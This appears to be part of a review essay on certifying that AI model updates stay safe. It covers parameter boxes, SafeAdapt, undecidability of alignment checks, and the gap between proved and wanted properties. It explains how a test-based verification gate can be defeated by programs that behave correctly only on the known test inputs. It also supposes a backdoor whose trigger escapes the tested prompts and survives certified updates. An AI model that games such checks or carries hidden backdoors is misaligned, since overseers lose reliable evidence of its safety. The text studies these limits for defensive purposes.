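Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for the largest box (a permitted interval for each parameter) in which every model meets a stated requirement, such as 90% accuracy on an earlier task. To certify a box, they replace each parameter with its interval and calculate, layer by layer, the range of scores the network could give each test example. If the lowest possible score for the correct class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, all models in the box classify that example correctly. An optimizer then enlarges the box as long as enough examples pass.

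When an update leaves the box, the method moves each parameter back to the nearest permitted value instead of rejecting the update, so the developer can use any training procedure. To protect several earlier tasks, the developer keeps the model inside the overlap of their boxes. This overlap can only shrink as tasks are added.

The certificate covers every model in the box, but only on the examples tested. Extending it to new examples from the same distribution reintroduces statistical error. For 95% confidence with 10,000 independent examples, the developer has to subtract about 1.2 percentage points from the certified accuracy. These examples have to be separate from the ones used to fit the box, or the result will be too optimistic.

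The largest box isn't always the most useful, because it may be wide only in parameters that don't help with the next task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, one pair at a time. Within the ordinary box, it reached 20% accuracy on the second pair. When they used a little data from the second task to choose which 82.5% of the parameters to freeze, accuracy rose to 73%, and the first task was still protected.

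This method doesn't yet cover large language models either. The calculated ranges get looser as networks get deeper and wider, and the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change. In their language experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept the language models frozen and updated only a linear classifier that labeled hate speech or sentiment from the models' numerical summaries of text. They certified useful minimum accuracies for these classifiers, but the result doesn't apply to the text a language model writes.

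*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same kind of box to reinforcement learning. The developer supplies a function that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead directly to a dangerous state. A policy, the rule that chooses actions, counts as safe if its preferred action is unmarked in every state where some action is marked. After each training step on a new task, the method moves the policy back into the certified box. In small grid worlds, this kept the policy safe on the original task, while a common method that only penalizes changes to important parameters sometimes lost the safe behavior.

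### What undecidability rules out

Better methods may certify larger regions, but no method can settle every case. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, models an AI as an arbitrary computer program, and self-modification as a fixed computable rule that turns each program into its successor. Safety is a property of the program's outputs on all possible inputs. The main theorem makes three assumptions about the rule:

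- If two programs behave identically, their successors do too.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and its successor is also unsafe.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the same safety status as its successor, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behavioral property if some programs have that property and others don't. Having the same safety status as its successor is such a property because it depends only on behavior (the first assumption), the program without output has it (the second), and some program lacks it (the third).

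The argument also works if the program that does nothing and its successor are both safe, so it still holds for a reader who finds it odd to call the first program unsafe.

Gumbau Mezquita also claims that even if the current program is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its successor will be. This doesn't follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input. The successor answers only the input 0, so it is unsafe whether or not the current program is safe, and an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable question in this example is whether the current program is safe.

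Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing. A counterexample is a program that passes every output through a fixed filter and can rewrite everything except the filter. The filter's guarantees about single outputs hold forever, even as the rest of the program changes. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting self-modification in such ways avoids the theorem, but counts it as a loss of generality.

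The theorem also allows gates that don't decide every case. A verification gate can reject any update it has no proof for, as the ball verifier does. In proof-carrying code, which Gumbau Mezquita discusses, the proposer must supply the proof and the gate only checks it. But the gate then rejects safe updates whose proofs are missing or too long.

In a further theorem, Gumbau Mezquita shows how to defeat any gate that runs finitely many tests and approves perfect results, by constructing a series of programs that behave correctly on the tested inputs and incorrectly on all others. The construction requires knowing the tests in advance, so it doesn't work against a gate that draws its inputs at random after the update is fixed. It also doesn't apply to gates that examine the program itself. For example, someone who reads a program consisting only of "return 0" knows its output for every input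 without testing it.

Gumbau Mezquita notes that an exhaustive check is possible in principle for any fixed finite system. That includes a neural network of fixed size that runs for a limited number of steps, but the check can take far too long to be practical.

### Is the proved property the one the developer wants?

A proof guarantees the stated property and nothing more. The gates in this section certify, or try to certify, rather narrow ones.

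| Gate | Stated property | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ball verifier, robot | No collisions on a fixed list of runs | A collision from another starting position |
| Ball verifier, GPT-2 | Perplexity below 32.6 | Fluent but harmful text |
| Ball verifier, Qwen | Safe answers to 10 or 50 prompts | A harmful answer to any other prompt |
| Certified boxes | Minimum accuracy on an earlier task | Rare but serious errors |
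| SafeAdapt | No marked action preferred in the original task | Hazards that exist only in the new task |

Scrivens replies that classifiers are restricted too, because their error rates hold only for the distribution they were tested on. This is true, but the verifier gives certainty only for the cases on its list, and for any others the developer is again relying on statistics. The main robot experiment used 100 pairs of start and target positions. If these were a random sample, a controller chosen beforehand that passed all 100 could still collide on up to 3% of other pairs, at 95% confidence. Even this bound may be too optimistic, because Scrivens chose the controller for its large margin after searching 5,000 candidates.

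SafeAdapt, by Anisimov and colleagues, has a similar gap. It guarantees safety on the original task while the policy learns a new one, but if the new task's grid has a hole where the original had solid ground, the certificate doesn't prevent the policy from walking into it. The developer would have to mark the new hazard and certify a new region.

Methods that certify a neighborhood also depend on the model at its center being safe. If nearby models behave similarly, a small update preserves the center's hidden flaws along with its good behavior. Suppose the Qwen model had a backdoor whose trigger appeared in none of the 50 prompts. The ball verifier would accept small updates that left the backdoor intact, even if its proof about the 50 prompts were correct. Its false accept rate would be well above zero when measured against the safety the developer wants. A developer who can't rule out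 such a flaw in the center has no evidence that only safe updates can produce, so the limits on classifiers apply to the ball verifier too.
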